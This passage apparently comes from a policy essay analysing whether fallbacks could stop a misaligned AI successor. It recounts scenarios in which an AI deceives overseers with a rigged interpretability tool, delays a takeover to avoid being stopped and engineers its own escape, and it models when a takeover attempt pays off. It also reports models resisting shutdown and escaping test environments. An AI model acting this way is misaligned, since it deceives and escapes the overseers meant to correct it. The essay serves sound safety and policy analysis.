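*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which people lose control without noticing. By December 2027, the American system Agent-5 advises most senior officials, who would feel its loss like losing their laptop and their best friend at once. It could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down. It prefers to gain influence gradually because a delay of a few years matters very little compared with the risk of being stopped.

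In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the successor understands what would make its overseers act. It has built them a tool for reading its internal workings that gives correct results in every test case but falsely reports that the successor's thoughts are harmless. Anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist. In December, the economy is booming, politics is friendlier, and every phone has impressive new apps. They describe that month as probably the last in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

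The change happens without an attack or alarm. The two governments don't agree to create Consensus-1 until 2029, more than a year later, so even perfectly written fallbacks in that agreement would have come too late. A fallback would have been useful in October 2027, when a committee overseeing the company OpenBrain voted 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, the predecessor of Agent-5.

In the scenario's other ending, two committee members vote differently, and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate. Researchers then isolate older versions and ask each the same questions. The copies can no longer agree on a story, so their lies contradict each other, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. It restarts an older model and builds a new one, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can follow. Safer-1 is still misaligned,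 but it cannot plot without being noticed. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. In this ending, detection, shutdown and keeping an old model in reserve all work.

The AI Futures Project has since questioned whether Agent-4 would be so easy to shut down. In its later scenario about competing AIs, Agent-4 prepares to escape in case people catch it. Fleeing alone would leave it with little compute, no allies and no excuse if anyone noticed. Because it handles much of OpenBrain's security, it instead lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. By the time the American president orders the shutdown, that copy is already running in China without the US government's knowledge.

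### Where the premises could fail

The parties would struggle to keep the fallbacks secret from the successor. To hide any of them, they would have to keep the details off every system the successor could read. Secrecy would also defeat the inspections that reassure rivals. If the parties shared the secret, thousands of officials and engineers might have to keep it for decades.

The premise that the successor is far more capable than people is easier to doubt. *Non-Technical Strategies for Confronting a Human-Level AI* describes a misaligned model, LLM-X, that is not far above human level. To become much smarter, it would have to design a stronger AI and make sure this AI shared its goals, which is the same alignment problem human engineers face. LLM-X decides this is too risky and escapes to other computers, where people still have a chance against it. A successor in the same position might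 avoid improving itself because it could create a rival.

That protection would last only until the AI solved the problem. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has the equivalent of 300,000 superhuman researchers working at 60 times human speed, and it solves it within months. OpenBrain has about ten human experts on alignment. Even an AI no more intelligent than the best humans could have an enormous advantage with that many copies.

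#### Goals that are only partly wrong

A successor could also be misaligned and still have little reason to seize control. Let a be its chance of success if it tries. Let v be what it gets from continuing to serve people, as a share of what full control would give it. If failure is worth nothing, trying is worthwhile only when

a > v

If the successor's goals are close to what people want, so that v is 0.9, it would need more than a 90 per cent chance of success, compared with more than 20 per cent if v were 0.2. Fallbacks that only made success uncertain could therefore hold back a slightly misaligned successor indefinitely. But a superintelligence might have a 99 per cent chance of success, which is enough even when v is 0.9. Even a slightly misaligned successor could be disastrous if its goal left out one thing people need and nobody could correct it.

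#### An AI that avoids risk

If the successor waits because people could still stop it, the parties gain time, but whether they benefit depends on how they use it. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the successor would have a 60 per cent chance of success if it acted this year and a 90 per cent chance if it acted next year. If the parties have a 10 per cent chance of catching it first, waiting gives it an 81 per cent chance of success, so it waits. If they have a 40 per cent chance of catching it, waiting lowers its chance of success to 54 per cent, so it does better to act now.

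Better detection would then provoke an earlier attempt, but the parties would stop the successor 40 per cent of the time instead of 19 per cent. A fixed shutdown date that could not be extended would have a similar effect, because a misaligned successor would have to act before it was ready or lose its chance. An aligned successor would also have to shut down on that date, so the parties would need a replacement.

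An AI with bad goals may show them before it is capable of deceiving anyone. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has called this a "sordid stumble", as opposed to a treacherous turn, in which the AI hides its goals until it can act on them. A sordid stumble is plausible for a system that grows more capable gradually under close observation. It is less plausible for a successor designed by AIs that are already superintelligent, because that successor might be able to deceive people from the start.

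#### Fallbacks that act early or automatically

Before the handover is complete, the successor is least likely to control everyone who could stop it. The parties could run it alongside their national systems for several years without giving it access to weapons or chip factories. During that time they could reject it without losing essential services. A deceptive successor would behave well throughout, but it would have to do so while AIs of similar strength examined it.

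Other fallbacks do not depend on anyone deciding to use them, such as chips that stop working unless they keep receiving "continue" messages, though the successor could still persuade people to keep sending them. The parties could also make vital systems harder to attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure against a future superintelligence. Such protection would work whether the AI was pursuing its own bad goals or obeying a hostile government, and nobody would have to detect misalignment first. But if the successor had designed or maintained the infrastructure, it would know the weaknesses better than anyone.

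### How the chances multiply

A rescue that depends on people has to succeed at several steps in a row. Suppose the parties have a 0.6 chance of detecting misalignment in time. If they do, they have a 0.7 chance of agreeing to stop the successor. The stop then works with a probability of 0.5, and if it works, they recover with a probability of 0.8:

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

All four numbers are invented. None looks hopeless, but together they mean the rescue fails five times out of six. To succeed half the time, the parties would need a chance of about 0.84 at every step. A good reserve cannot make up for poor detection, since even certain recovery would raise the overall chance of success only to 0.21.

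Engineers often use calculations like this for machines, where failures are not deliberate. A hostile successor could undermine every step at once by hiding evidence, encouraging disputes between governments, weakening the switches and damaging the reserves. The table shows what happens if it lowers each step's chance of success by a third.

| Step | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
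| Detection in time | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Agreement to stop | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| A stop that works | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Recovery | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| All four | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Adding a separate route to safety can help more than improving one step of an existing route. Suppose a fixed shutdown date had an independent 20 per cent chance of saving the parties, whether or not they had noticed anything. The total without interference would then rise from 17 to 33 per cent. The two routes would not be fully independent, however, because the same engineers would build both and the same successor would oppose both.

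The argument that fallbacks are futile is also weaker because, even if the successor is misaligned, four more premises must all be true. If each had an independent probability of 0.8, all four would be true only 41 per cent of the time, and fallbacks might work the other 59 per cent. However, the premises are not independent. If the successor is far more capable than people, it will very likely also know the fallbacks, wait long enough and gain control. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how capable the successor would be.

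### What present systems do

Palisade Research, an American non-profit, reported in 2025 that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown so they could finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the behaviour and blamed ambiguous instructions. When they told the models explicitly that the shutdown took priority over the task, every model they tried complied every time. Palisade later found that clearer wording reduced the resistance but did not always remove it.

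These studies are therefore poor evidence that models want to survive, and better evidence that a model trained hard to finish tasks may treat a shutdown as an obstacle. Clear instructions would probably fix this in a system that is trying to do as it is told, but they would not stop a successor that understood a shutdown order and had decided to ignore it.

The ability to copy itself also matters, because a switch is useless against copies nobody can find. The UK AI Security Institute tests the separate skills an AI would need to copy itself without permission. In 2025 it concluded that leading models had many of these skills but did not yet pose a credible threat. Later that year it reported that average success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 to 60 per cent since 2023. These were controlled tests of models that are now outdated, and real computer networks have defenders.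 But if progress has continued, a successor built years from now would probably have this ability from the start.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broken into the AI company Hugging Face without instructions. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that this led Anthropic to check its own tests, where it found three cases of its models entering other organisations' systems. Meta, the company Frontier Security and the UK AI Security Institute also reported possible rogue behaviour. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who called the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence" so far of what losing control could look like.

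People noticed these failures and were able to stop the models, which fits Goertzel's idea of a stumble better than Bostrom's treacherous turn. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli startup, which may have left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake, so one error could have defeated containment at three rival companies. Anthropic also found its own cases only after a competitor's disclosure led it to check. After a settlement, no competitor would be running a separate system whose failures could prompt such a check.

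### Drastic measures against an AI that has spread

If copies of the successor were running on computers around the world, shutting down its official data centres would not be enough. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He considered them only for an AI about to cause a catastrophe.

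The most destructive fallback is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would expose only about 100,000 square kilometres to a strong pulse, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150. Nobody can know in advance how much equipment this would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly shielded. The pulses would also cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and the AI might restore itself from backups. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

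Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies to spread and coordinate, but the internet was built to survive damage. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private links. Vermeer thinks governments could disrupt the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses, but that a capable AI might find ways around this. A shutdown would immediately harm finance, emergency services and industrial controls. Even if it succeeded, it would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without the internet to coordinate their work.

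The last option is to release other software against the rogue AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needed. Another would find and delete the AI's copies. He considers such tools relatively more promising but highly speculative. A program restricted enough to stay safely under human control might be unable to defeat the rogue AI, and loosening those restrictions might create a second danger. The program's main advantage would be access to whole data centres provided by its owners, while the rogue AI had to scavenge for computing power.

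Parties to a settlement would have dismantled the kind of AI that could serve as a hunter, and a reserve of 1 or 2 per cent of the successor's compute would be a weak substitute. If the successor still controlled its official data centres, it would also have the advantage that Vermeer attributes to the hunter, so the parties would need to secure or destroy those data centres first.

The parties to a joint project would also be better placed than a country acting alone because they could plan their response together. Vermeer looked only at measures one country could take without warning, and he concludes that planning with others beforehand would make less destructive ones possible. The parties could agree in advance how to cut power to every known data centre, isolate national networks and signal to each other that a military action was not aimed at them. Vermeer also concludes that the lack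 of good tools for responding makes prevention more important.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises suggest that governments would also struggle to identify who was attacking them. In one exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to establish who was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it. Under a settlement, the attacker could be the successor, a party secretly using its reserve, or a country that never signed. A misaligned successor would gain from making its attack look like a rival power's.

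### When to rely on fallbacks and when to delay the handover

Fallbacks are most useful against a successor that is dangerous but not far ahead of the people and older AIs opposing it. Against a weaker system, ordinary security would probably be enough. Suppose the parties think that a misaligned successor has a 30 per cent chance of being slightly ahead of them, a 40 per cent chance of being clearly ahead and a 30 per cent chance of being far beyond them. If the fallbacks work 50, 17 and 1 per cent of the time in these cases, they work about 22 per cent of the time overall:

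0.3 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.17 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.22

About two thirds of this protection comes from the case where the successor is only slightly ahead. Doubling the chance of defeating one far beyond human ability would add less than half a percentage point. Limiting the successor's capability would help much more. If the chances of the three cases became 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the fallbacks would work 35 per cent of the time.

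Parties to a settlement could limit the successor's capability by capping the computation used to train it. MIRI's proposed agreement, for example, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². But nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and better algorithms keep raising the capability that a given amount can produce. A capped successor would also bring smaller benefits and might fall behind a state outside the settlement.

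The parties could also put more effort into deciding whether to hand over at all. In the earlier payoff model, a sound successor is worth 100, and life after a successful fallback is worth 60. Suppose the chance of misalignment is 10 per cent and the fallbacks work 17 per cent of the time. Doubling the fallbacks' success rate to 34 per cent would raise the value of the settlement by about 1. Reducing the chance of misalignment from 10 to 8.9 per cent would do the same. Neither is easy, and nobody knows which would be harder. But work on alignment does not give a party a reserve it could use to defect, and it helps even if the successor is far too capable for any fallback to work.

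Delaying the handover would help only if researchers used the time to find tests that catch what current tests miss. Meanwhile, the rivalry that led to the settlement would continue unless the parties also agreed to slow down.

How much risk the parties should accept depends on how much they would lose by waiting. Suppose that keeping separate national systems is worth 80 to each party. With no fallbacks, handing over is worthwhile if the chance of misalignment is below 20 per cent. That limit rises to 22 per cent with fallbacks that work 17 per cent of the time, and to 29 per cent with fallbacks that work half the time. If the alternative is a dangerous race worth only 60, handing over is worthwhile at a risk of up to 45 per cent, even with fallbacks that work 17 per cent of the time.

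Too much faith in the fallbacks could therefore do harm. Suppose the chance of misalignment is 25 per cent, separate systems are worth 80, and the parties believe that their fallbacks work half the time. They expect the settlement to be worth 82.5, so they sign. If the fallbacks work only 17 per cent of the time, the settlement is worth about 77.6, and the parties would have done better to wait.
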